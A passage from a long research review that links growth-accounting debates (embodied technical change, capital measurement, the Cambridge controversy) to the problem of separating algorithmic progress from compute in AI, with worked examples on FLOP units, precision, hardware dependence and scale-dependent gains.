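The price index also matters. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh had done a similar study with official prices, which imply that q grew by only 1.23 percent a year. Using their data, Oulton found that progress in equipment accounted for 37 percent of long-run growth, or 26 percent of TFP growth. Oulton concluded that prices were the main reason for the difference between the two studies. On these figures, though, the method matters about as much, since changing only the price data lowers the share from 58 percent to 37, and changing only the method lowers it to 38.

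Oulton also shows that what Greenwood and colleagues call investment-specific progress is a difference in ordinary TFP growth between industries. If both industries have the same production function apart from a multiplier, the growth of q equals TFP growth in the equipment industry minus TFP growth in the consumer goods industry. A better aircraft counts as embodied progress for the airline and as disembodied progress for the manufacturer. If the production functions differ, prices can be a misleading measure of this difference. For example, if making equipment takes more capital and less labour than making consumer goods, rising wages make equipment relatively cheaper and raise q, even if technology improves at the same rate in both industries.

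Because of this ambiguity, Solow objected to how Jorgenson and Griliches revised capital input. Counting better machines as more capital can shrink the residual quickly, but he did not believe that whoever profits from an improvement is always its source.

### Evidence from factories

Sakellaris and Wilson looked for the effect of newer machines on production instead of using equipment prices. Their data covered 24,404 US manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1996, with the full investment history of each plant. They illustrate the method with two plants that both opened in 1980. One made 55 percent of its investment in the first year and 5 percent in each of the next nine. The other invested 5 percent a year until 1989, when it made the remaining 55 percent. If the plants are otherwise identical, any difference in their output in 1989 reflects the difference in the age of their machines.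 Real plants differ in this way because they tend to invest in bursts. Over 17 years, the average plant does half its investment in three of those years.

Hall's problem remains, because the older machines in such a comparison are both of an earlier vintage and more worn, and the plant data show only the combined effect. To separate the two, Sakellaris and Wilson took rates of wear from Federal Reserve estimates, which are based on engineering information about how long equipment lasts. They attributed changes common to all plants in a year, and steady trends within each industry, to disembodied progress.

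Their first estimate was that each year's equipment was almost 8 percent better than the previous year's. This assumed that all plants used their machines with equal intensity. When they used energy consumption to correct for differences in intensity, the estimate rose to 17 percent. Their preferred figure is about 12 percent, three to four times Hulten's rate. At that rate, the effective stock of equipment grew about three times faster than economists had commonly estimated, and embodied progress accounted for about two thirds of all technical change in manufacturing.

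The estimate depends heavily on the figures for wear. If equipment wears out faster than the Federal Reserve estimates imply, some of the 12 percent is wear and not progress. An earlier study by Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort, which assumed that maintenance fully offsets wear, implied a higher rate, 15 to 21 percent. The estimate would also be too high if well-managed plants both invest more recently and produce more for reasons unrelated to their equipment. But Gordon could not find enough price data for many kinds of equipment, so a figure well above his is plausible.

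| Study | Coverage | Yearly improvement in equipment | Contribution of embodied progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulten | US manufacturing, 1949–83 | 3.44% | About 20% of growth in the residual |
| Greenwood and colleagues | US economy, 1954–90 | 3.21% | 58% of long-run growth in consumption per hour |
| Sakellaris and Wilson | US manufacturing plants, 1972–96 | About 12% (8 to 17%) | About two thirds of technical change |

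### The productivity slowdown

Adjusting capital for quality makes the unexplained slowdown in productivity growth after 1973 larger. The official residual grew much more slowly after that year, but Greenwood and Jovanovic found no slowdown in the improvement of equipment. If anything, improvement sped up. Sakellaris and Wilson cite one estimate that the rate rose from about 3 to 5 percent a year after 1975. Counting this improvement as capital growth therefore takes more out of the residual in the later period.

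Greenwood and Jovanovic suggest that firms needed time to learn how to use computers and other new equipment. In their simulation, the rate of improvement in equipment rises from 3.5 to 5 percent a year, and workers are inefficient at first with each new generation of machines. Output per hour stalls and takes about thirty years to return to the path it would have followed without the acceleration. Without this initial inefficiency, the return takes ten years less. The time firms spend on training and reorganisation is a kind of investment, but the national accounts do not record it as output, so measured productivity is too low during the transition.

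The simulation shows that the explanation could be right, but it is not strong evidence that it is. The length of the slowdown depends on several values that Greenwood and Jovanovic chose to control the speed of learning and adoption.

### Capital as the carrier of progress

Economists have recently asked whether nearly all progress could come through capital. According to a theorem of the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, an economy can grow at a steady rate with stable income shares only if technical change acts as if it made labour more productive, unless the production function is like Solow's, in which capital's share never changes. This is a problem for that idea if most new technology takes the form of better machines.

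Jones and Liu, in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, offer a way around the obstacle. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Capital can improve by doing existing tasks better or by taking over tasks from labour. When capital and labour are poor substitutes, better machines reduce capital's share of income, because their output becomes cheap while the economy still needs the work that people do. Automating more tasks raises capital's share. The two effects can cancel, so growth can be steady even though all the progress occurs in capital.

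*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026; a different Jones) applies a similar model to US data covering about 70 years for the whole economy and 40 for selected industries. In the model, machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and both can change over time, along with a multiplier for everything else. The paper finds that machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and the multiplier combined, and that this combined growth was small or even negative. Jones and Tonetti conclude that most past TFP growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

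Their model also shows why an aggregate production function can hide this. Suppose that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so extra output of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines do half the tasks and people do the rest. Machines then become 30 percent more productive and take over another tenth of all tasks, while people get no better at any task. If all tasks matter equally, a researcher using the function Y = F(aK, bL) would measure a 10 percent fall in the productivity of capital, a, and a 56 percent rise in that of labour, b, because the machines are now spread over more tasks and the workers are concentrated on fewer. The researcher would conclude that progress had favoured labour, although only the machines had improved. Estimates for the United States do show negative capital-augmenting change, and Jones and Tonetti confirm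 this in their own data.

It is also hard to attribute growth to automation. A firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Yet when Jones and Tonetti hold the set of automated tasks at its 1950 level and let everything else change as it did, almost all TFP growth in private business up to 2023 disappears. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but this would have added little because the slowest tasks would still have limited output.

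Jones and Tonetti warn that these preliminary numbers will change, and they used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. Their findings also conflict with Jones and Liu's estimates for manufacturing, which show little growth since 1960 in the average productivity of machines at the tasks they perform. Jones and Liu assume that labour productivity is constant and that there is no other source of progress, while Jones and Tonetti allow both to vary.

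## Can compute be measured apart from the technology built into it?

Estimates of embodied progress and every split between capital and technology depend on how economists count a better machine. From the 1950s to the 1970s, economists argued over whether careful counting would eliminate the residual, and whether a mixed stock of machines could be measured as a single quantity at all. Researchers studying AI count arithmetic operations instead of machines, which requires no prices or interest rates, but they still have to decide which operations to treat as equal.

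### Measuring the residual away

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that most of the residual came from errors in measuring output and inputs. They started with conventional figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, when output grew by about 3.5 percent a year, and made five cumulative corrections.

| Correction added | Residual, percent a year | Share of output growth that inputs explain |
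|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52% |
| Weights for combining capital with labour, and investment with consumption | 1.49 | 54% |
| Prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61% |
| Hours that machines run and people work | 0.96 | 72% |
| Weights on different kinds of capital | 0.58 | 83% |
| Weights on workers with different schooling | 0.10 | 97% |

The price correction matters because statisticians calculate the quantity of capital bought by dividing spending by a price index. The official index for buildings tracked wages and material costs, so it missed gains in builders' efficiency. Jorgenson and Griliches replaced it with prices of finished structures. For equipment, they substituted the price index for consumer durables, which had risen less. When the index rises more slowly, the same spending counts as more capital, so measured input grows faster and the residual shrinks.

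The weight on each kind of capital reflects what it must earn. Suppose a firm can put $100 into a machine that loses 20 percent of its value a year or into a building that loses 2 percent, and investors expect a 10 percent return on either. The machine must earn $30 a year and the building $12. Jorgenson and Griliches reasoned that capital contributes its yearly services to production, so a dollar of machinery should count 2.5 times as much as a dollar of building. A shift from buildings to machines then raises capital input even if the total value of the stock doesn't change.

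They did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant. In their view, people accumulate knowledge at a cost, as they do other capital, so a full count of inputs would already include most of it.

Denison estimated the residual at 1.37 percentage points a year, compared with 0.10 in Jorgenson and Griliches. *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (Denison, 1969) went through the gap item by item. Using the same years for both studies, 1950 to 1962, raised the Jorgenson and Griliches figure to 0.30. After Denison also matched the definitions and updated the data, a gap of 1.01 points remained, and 0.58 of it came from the adjustment for the hours that machines ran.

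Jorgenson and Griliches based that adjustment on the trend in factories' use of electric motors, but they applied it to all capital and land, including houses and farmland. Denison estimated that motor-driven factory machines made up at most 1.4 percent of all input, and he called the assumption "truly magnificent in its implausibility". Limiting the trend to those machines would have cut its effect from 0.58 points to about 0.03.

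Denison also objected to counting machine-hours at all. Suppose two industries each own $1 million of equipment and earn a 10 percent return on it, but one runs its machines 120 hours a week and the other 40. An hour of machine time then earns three times as much in the second industry. If half of the second industry's equipment moves to the first, total machine-hours rise by 25 percent, but the equipment still earns $200,000 in total. Counting hours would therefore show an increase in capital when only its distribution between the industries had changed.

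Denison was largely right about the main number. Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, recounts that Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study over the next few years and assigned a much larger part of growth to productivity, though the two sides still disagreed about capital. The choice of years had also made the residual in the original study look smaller. Jorgenson and Griliches reported that starting in 1953 would have left a residual of 0.72 percent a year after every correction.

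In 2001 Solow regretted that a "minor and misguided side issue", the quality of capital goods, had obscured the important work in Jorgenson and Griliches's paper. His objection to crediting capital with every improvement in machines is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain why their residual vanished. The nearest thing in the paper to a quality adjustment was its correction for errors in the prices of investment goods. By their own breakdown, those errors had added only 0.28 points a year to the residual through capital input. Denison went further and found nothing in their procedures that moved embodied progress from the residual into capital.

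Jorgenson and Griliches set a useful standard for such adjustments. Counting a new machine as more capital is legitimate if separate evidence, such as the relative prices of old and new machines, supports it. If an economist instead infers the machine's quality from the rise in productivity, the residual disappears by definition.

### The Cambridge controversy

In the early 1950s Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge in England, asked what unit economists use to measure capital, the K in a production function. Capital includes things as different as looms, ships and ovens, so economists usually add them up by value. But a machine's value is what its future earnings are worth today, which depends on the rate of profit used to discount them. Using K to explain the rate of profit is therefore circular. Robinson's colleague Piero Sraffa gave the criticism a rigorous basis in a 1960 book. Paul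 Samuelson and Solow, both at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the other side, so the dispute became known as the Cambridge capital controversy.

In the earlier example, if investors expect a return of 5 percent instead of 10, the machine must earn $25 and the building $7, so a dollar of machinery counts as 3.6 dollars of building instead of 2.5, even though neither has physically changed. In a footnote, Jorgenson and Griliches replied to Robinson that an economist can find the quantity of capital services by dividing capital's income by the price of those services. They conceded that this works only if markets pay capital what it contributes, so the resulting quantity cannot be used to test whether markets do so.

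The most damaging result for the idea of a quantity of capital was reswitching, in which firms abandon a technique as the rate of profit falls and return to it as the rate falls further. Samuelson gave an example in 1966 with two ways of making champagne. Method A takes 7 units of labour two years before the champagne is ready. Method B takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. Costs build up at the rate of profit, r, so in units of the wage

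cost of A = 7(1 + r)²
cost of B = 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

| Rate of profit per year | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

At a zero rate of profit, A is cheaper because it uses less labour. At moderate rates, B is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and accrues only a year of interest. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because three years of compound interest on B's first 2 units of labour outweigh that advantage.

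In the standard theory, a lower rate of profit makes capital cheaper, so firms move to methods that use more of it. When the rate falls from 150 to 75 percent, firms switch from method A to method B, which implies that B uses more capital. When it falls from 75 percent to zero, they switch back, which implies that A uses more. Neither method changes physically, so no measure of their capital that ignores the rate of profit can rank them correctly in both cases.

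Samuelson accepted the result. Its practical importance is less clear, because economists who later searched national input–output tables rarely found reswitching. Economists kept using growth accounting, but without a general proof that an economy's capital can be added into one number.

Franklin Fisher worked out in 1965 when different kinds of machine can be added into a single total. He assumed constant returns to scale and workers distributed among the machines to produce as much as possible. Under those assumptions, the total exists only if the kinds of machine differ only by a multiplier. A new loom must be equivalent to a fixed number of old looms, no matter how many people work with it. Solow's vintage model assumes this, with the multiplier e^(λv).

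### When a good fit is guaranteed

Felipe and McCombie's objection, that the accounting identity alone would make a production function fit well, builds on an argument that Anwar Shaikh published in 1974. If labour's share of income, s, is constant, adding up the identity's growth rates over time gives

Y = B · K^(1−s) · L^s

where B is a constant multiplied by w^s · r^(1−s), with w the wage and r the return on capital. This is the production function that economists most often estimate, and Shaikh had obtained it without assuming anything about production. Any economy with stable income shares will appear to obey it. To make the point, he invented data whose points spelled the word HUMBUG when plotted, put them through Solow's 1957 procedure, and obtained an excellent fit.

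Solow replied that the invented data fitted badly once he required technology to improve at a steady rate. A meaningful test needs some such restriction, because if A can take any value in any year, it absorbs every departure from the curve and no data could count against the function. Felipe and McCombie, however, regard even good fits with a smooth trend as approximations to the identity.

The effective-compute formula, C = f(A·T), is open to part of this criticism. For any record of capability and training compute, and any function f that keeps rising, some series for A makes the formula exactly true. Suppose a capability score rises 3-fold while compute rises 100-fold. If capability is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.2, effective compute rose 243-fold (3^(1/0.2)), so algorithms improved 2.4-fold. If the power is 0.3, effective compute rose only 39-fold, so algorithms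 got worse by a factor of about 2.6. Both versions match the record exactly, so the history of C and T can't be used to tell which is right, or whether either is.

The missing evidence has to come from outside that history. A scaling law supplies it, because researchers hold A constant when they train one recipe at several sizes. Unlike an identity, a scaling law makes predictions that could be wrong, since the results might not lie on a smooth curve or the curve might not predict larger runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

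The independent curve establishes f for one recipe, but not that a new recipe differs from the old one by a single multiplier A. Testing that requires training both recipes at more than one scale. The study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues uses a weaker but still useful test, which assumes that A grows at a steady rate. Solow imposed the same restriction on Shaikh's data, and it means the equation could have fitted badly.

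Studies that measure output in money have less protection against errors in their price indices. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for inference give the same 12.5-fold gain whether calculated from quantities or from prices, but this match doesn't confirm the gain. The quantities on both sides of the comparison are spending divided by price, so either calculation can be rearranged into the other, and the two would match even if both price indices were wrong.

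### The FLOP as a unit of capital

Robinson's objection does not apply to a count of operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and that figure does not depend on interest rates or chip prices.

Counting operations also follows Jorgenson and Griliches rather than Denison, because it attributes improvements in chips to capital. Denison followed the usual practice of valuing capital goods by what they would cost to make at a common date. If a new chip does twice the arithmetic of an old one but costs the same to make, it counts as one chip, and the improvement stays in the residual. In Korinek and McKelvey's data for inference in 2024, the remaining factor is 12.5 if the input is physical compute and 16 if it is spending.

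Computers had raised the same issue decades earlier. In *Panel Discussion*, Denison, Hulten and colleagues considered how a price index like the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index for computers affects productivity figures. Denison began by noting how differently the index behaved from prices in general.

Jorgenson and Griliches recognised that the right unit is not always obvious. One can measure fuel in tons or by heat content, and a tractor's work in hours or horsepower-hours. Their rule was to choose the unit in which the marginal products of different items always move in proportion. If a ton of one fuel is sometimes worth two tons of another and sometimes three, but a unit of heat from either is always worth the same, heat is the correct unit.

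Applied to chips, the rule requires one chip to be equivalent to a fixed number of another for every algorithm. This is Fisher's condition with algorithms in place of workers, and real chips don't satisfy it. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 3.2 times the older A100's 312 trillion, but it can read only 1.6 times as much data from memory, 3.35 trillion bytes a second against 2.04 trillion. An algorithm that does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads can therefore run 3.2 times as fast on the H100, while one that keeps fetching new data runs only 1.6 times as fast.

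Suppose two algorithms produce equally good models. One performs 100 operations for each byte it reads and needs 10^24 operations in all. The other performs 500 operations per byte and needs twice as many operations. Assuming that each runs as fast as the chip's arithmetic or memory allows, the training times are:

| Algorithm | Operations | A100 chip-hours | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by memory | 1 × 10^24 | 1.36 million | 0.83 million |
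| Limited by arithmetic | 2 × 10^24 | 1.78 million | 0.56 million |

The memory-limited algorithm needs fewer chip-hours on the old chip, and the arithmetic-limited one needs fewer on the new chip. A sensible lab would change algorithms when it changed chips, and its training run would then use less than half as many chip-hours. Someone applying the effective-compute formula would see training compute double with no gain in capability, and would conclude that algorithms had become half as efficient.

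EfficientNet, the image classifier with the largest efficiency gain in Hernandez and Brown's study, saves operations by using filters that process each layer of the image separately, but these filters leave much of a modern chip's arithmetic capacity idle. When its designers at Google produced a second version in 2021, they replaced some of them with ordinary filters that need more operations but train faster. The 44-fold fall in operations between AlexNet and EfficientNet therefore doesn't mean that training time on a given chip also fell 44-fold.

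Memory also affects how many operations a run performs. During training, a chip first computes the model's prediction, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first and uses its intermediate results, which the chip normally stores. A lab short of memory can discard these results and recompute them, which raises the total from 3 units of arithmetic to 4. The model is the same, but if every operation is counted, the run uses a third more compute and the algorithm appears 25 percent less efficient. Many published estimates avoid this by counting only the operations that the model's design requires. Estimates based on chip-hours may include the repeated work.

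### Lower precision as chip progress or algorithmic progress

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. An operation on 8-bit numbers is less exact than one on 16-bit numbers, but needs less circuitry and moves less data. The H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, then learns to train an equally capable model with the same number of 8-bit operations, which takes half as long on the same chips. If a researcher counts every floating-point operation as one unit, whatever its precision, compute T is still 10^24 and algorithmic efficiency A is unchanged. The gain appears as faster hardware, since each chip now delivers twice as many FLOP a second. If a researcher instead counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, because the chip can do two in the time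 of one, T has halved for the same capability, so A has doubled.

The choice can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose the lab also triples its chip-hours, and unrelated improvements in its methods halve the number of operations needed for a given result. Together with the change in precision, these raise effective compute 3 × 2 × 2 = 12-fold, measured against the original 16-bit recipe.

| Unit of compute | Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share of log growth |
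|---|---|---|---|
| Any floating-point operation | 6-fold | 2-fold | 28% |
| 16-bit equivalent | 3-fold | 4-fold | 56% |

Both researchers have seen the same chips, bills and models, and neither has made an arithmetic error. Training with 8-bit operations could also require more operations. If the run needed 10 percent more, the first researcher would record a 9 percent fall in algorithmic efficiency from this change, even though the run took 45 percent less time.

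The rule that Jorgenson and Griliches proposed cannot settle the question, because the relative value of different operations depends on the algorithm. An 8-bit operation is worth as much as a 16-bit one in a recipe that tolerates low precision, but nothing in a recipe that breaks down at low precision. Choosing a unit of compute therefore requires a judgement about algorithms. Robinson similarly objected that the value of capital depends on the rate of profit. The problem is less serious for compute, because researchers can state which precision a run used and convert between units, whereas nobody can convert a national capital stock to its quantity at a different rate of profit without recalculating all the prices.

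The gain from 8-bit arithmetic is also hard to divide between chips and training methods. It requires both chips with fast 8-bit floating-point circuits, which the A100 lacked, and training methods that keep small rounding errors from building up. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work of training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Its method would have saved little time on older chips, and the 8-bit circuits would have been of little use for training with older methods.

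### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this dependence in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had an early form of the networks used for images, as well as backpropagation, the central training method. Both need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel, but ordinary processors were designed to carry out varied instructions one after another. The methods became dominant only after researchers began running them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

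Hooker describes how Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This is the closest parallel in AI to embodied technical change, because the method helps only once the right equipment is available. The parallel is inexact because the new technology in Solow's model is inside the new machine, whereas backpropagation was public knowledge that would run on any computer, and the graphics chips were already on sale. Researchers had lacked software that let them use backpropagation with the chips. An accountant who measured compute in FLOP would see mainly cheaper operations and credit the hardware, while one who measured it in dollars would see a large unexplained gain, and neither would identify the software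 as the cause.

AI researchers can run old algorithms on new chips and new algorithms on old ones. Economists could not run a 1990 production method on a 1950 loom, so they had Hall's problem of choosing labels for what they observed. In the table of chip-hours above, such a test would give four numbers and identify the best match. It would also show that the gain from changing the algorithm depends on the chip, so no single figure would measure the algorithm's contribution.

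Hooker's historical examples are good evidence that hardware affects which methods succeed. The stronger suggestion, that better methods have lost because no suitable chip existed, is harder to support. For example, capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, rely on operations that run slowly on current accelerators, and nobody knows how they would perform after a decade of chips built for them. A measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore describes only the methods that suited the chips of the day.

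### AI as a single kind of capital

One response is to stop separating compute from the technology built into it. Bontadini and colleagues define AI capital as a combination of software, data and compute, and price the finished model.

Much of this capital doesn't appear in the accounts of the industries that use it. A firm that buys a server records an investment, but a firm that pays a cloud company for access to a model records a running cost, and the capital appears on the provider's books. Bontadini and colleagues treat such payments as rent on capital that the user doesn't record. For example, if the annual rent on AI capital is 50 percent of its value, a firm that spends $1 million a year on AI services is using $2 million of unrecorded capital. The errors roughly cancel in national totals, unless providers earn monopoly profits, but they make AI look more concentrated among its producers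 than it is.

Measuring the quantity of AI capital requires a price at constant quality. The traditional tool is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for characteristics such as speed or memory. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, traces the method's history and connects it to his work with Jorgenson on capital services. Bontadini and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to AI, because progress often comes in jumps rather than through gradual improvement in a stable list of characteristics.

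Instead they collected the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and divided each price per token by the model's score on Epoch AI's combined capability index. They gave less weight to models launched at premium prices and left out two outliers, including DeepSeek's R1, whose very low price they considered a deliberate attempt to enter the market. The unadjusted price fell by 24.5 percent a year, and the capability-adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval, 14 to 56 percent).

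Dividing by the score assumes that a model scoring 150 supplies 15 percent more AI than one scoring 130. The scale doesn't support this because its zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the same two models would be 9 percent apart.

The figures in this preliminary draft are also inconsistent. Because both trends come from the same models and weights, the gap between them implies that the average score rose by about 23 percent a year. But the draft reports that the index rose by 8 points a year at first and by 15 points a year after April 2024, on a scale where a leading model of June 2024 scored about 130. That is at most about 12 percent a year, which would mean the adjusted price fell by roughly 33 percent.

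A larger disagreement comes from different definitions of constant quality. Bontadini and colleagues measure the cost of a unit of the newest capability, which fell 38.5 percent a year, so a dollar bought 1.6 times as much AI as the year before. Korinek and McKelvey measure the cost of buying an old capability again, and in their index the price of a token fell 35-fold a year. The slower rate is closer to the experience of a firm that needs the best model available, and the faster rate is closer to that of a firm whose task an older model could already do.

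## What happens to the split when algorithms gain more at larger scale?

The formula C = f(A·T) assumes that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every training scale. If a new method matches the old one with a third of the compute at 10^15 FLOP, it should also do so at 10^25. Scale-dependent algorithms violate this assumption because their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence that the biggest improvements in language models have been scale-dependent.

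Much of the evidence compares the LSTM (long short-term memory network) with the Transformer. The LSTM, the leading design for language until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Nearly all current language models are based on the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once.

### Gains in small training runs

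Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study of language models implies. They used ablation, swapping one component of a modern recipe for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The test model was a Transformer trained on web text, with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and compared variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all could reach.

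The gains were modest. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals made training 1.87 times as efficient. The corresponding figures were 1.67 for replacing an older parameter-updating algorithm with Adam, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, and 1.17 for a newer activation function. Three schedules for adjusting the learning rate differed by less than 5 percent.

These gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the components' separate gains gave 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but multiplying all the separate gains gave 21.7. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T. Removing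 a part from a recipe designed around it makes the part look more valuable than it was when engineers first adopted it.

They estimate that the remaining innovations of the period, which they took from other studies, contributed a gain of less than 10-fold. The total at small scale is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Two changes that gain with scale

To see whether the gains grow, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to about 20 or 30 million parameters. For each design they fitted the curve

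loss − 1.9 = a × T^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the removable loss by 19 percent for a Transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM.

This small difference in slope has a large effect on the compute-equivalent gain. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in T. The ratio was 7.9 at the small scale of the ablations and 29 at larger scale. Extrapolating the curves to the compute researchers used in 2017 gives a ratio of 77.

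*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had estimated the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, using the training compute published with the original design. This estimate is the same order of magnitude as 77-fold and comes from real runs at about that scale. But those runs were for translation, and the 50-fold figure exaggerates the gain because it compares one Transformer with several older models working together.

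Most later improvements to the Transformer don't change the slope much. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, and the choice of optimizer also made little difference to the slope.

The exception is how labs divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 that labs spend most of any increase on size, so that ten times more compute would mean 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, nicknamed Chinchilla after the model that its authors trained, implies 2.8 times more parameters and 3.5 times more text. Assuming that the DeepMind law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching, which gives these values:

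| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6-fold |
| 10^18 | 1.1-fold |
| 10^20 | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 | 7.3-fold |

The older rule was almost right for runs between about 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and became substantially inefficient only above that. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

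### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues then combined these results and evaluated them at the compute of leading models in each year from 2012 to 2023. The current version of their paper, from November 2026, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. Commentators often quote larger numbers, such as 21,400 times, from earlier calculations that ran to 2025.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
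|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer following the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two changes thus account for 88 percent of the gain on a log scale. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements that the researchers did not test.

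In 2012 there was no Transformer, and the 352-fold gain did not arrive all at once in 2017 either. It grew as labs trained larger models. The compute of leading models rose about 4.2-fold a year, and 4.2^0.39 is about 1.75, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have widened 1.75-fold a year without a single new idea. Applying the residual method to such a period, with the LSTM as the reference algorithm, would show effective compute growing as T^1.39 and training compute growing as T. The method would credit algorithms with 0.39 ÷ 1.39, or 28 percent, of the log growth in effective compute. (With the Transformer as the reference, it would credit them with nothing.)

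Byrnes gives a similar example and concludes that the halving time of about eight months in the 2024 study is mostly "a weird artifact" of its method. He puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. A commenter on his post defended the study, arguing that its data include many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so the fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. But compute and date rose together, so separating their effects would take plentiful data. The fitted equation also uses the same exponents for old and new models, so it cannot represent a change in slope.

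The objection is weaker against studies that take the weight on compute from recent models. Ho and colleagues estimated their slopes from the LLaMA models, which are Transformers, so the Transformer's better scaling counts as part of compute's contribution and cannot inflate their estimate of 6-fold a year. The same is true of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers only recent models and attributes frontier progress mainly to compute. The 2024 study, whose data go back to 2012, attributes part of the Transformer's scaling advantage to algorithms. Each calculation is correct for the scaling curve it uses, but the curves differ.

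### A model in which algorithms need compute

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues reduces the problem to two formulas. In the usual one, algorithms and compute multiply:

C = A·T

Here capability is on a scale that would simply track training compute if methods never changed. The alternative is an extreme case of progress that pays off only at large scale:

C = min(A, T)·T

The function min(A, T) equals the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that, they have no effect until compute catches up. For example, if A and T both start at 100, raising A alone leaves the minimum at 100.

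| Case | A | T | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Double algorithms only | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Double compute only | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Double both | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the second formula, doubling A alone leaves capability unchanged, doubling T alone doubles it, and doubling both quadruples it. A researcher who sees only the first and last rows would calculate A as C/T, find that it rose from 100 to 200, and credit algorithms with half of the fourfold gain on a log scale.

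That arithmetic is correct under both formulas. People usually conclude from a half share for algorithms that progress would have continued at half speed without any more compute, which is true only under the first formula. Under the second, progress would have stopped. With T fixed at 100, capability can never exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. The half of the gain that the method credits to algorithms requires both inputs, so no division of it between them would predict what happens when one stops growing.

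In the model, a scaling experiment can also mislead researchers about the effect of algorithms. At the starting point, training the current recipe with twice the compute doubles capability, so the elasticity with respect to compute is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same elasticity for algorithms in their main calculation, which is correct for C = A·T. In the alternative, the elasticity with respect to further algorithmic improvement is zero.

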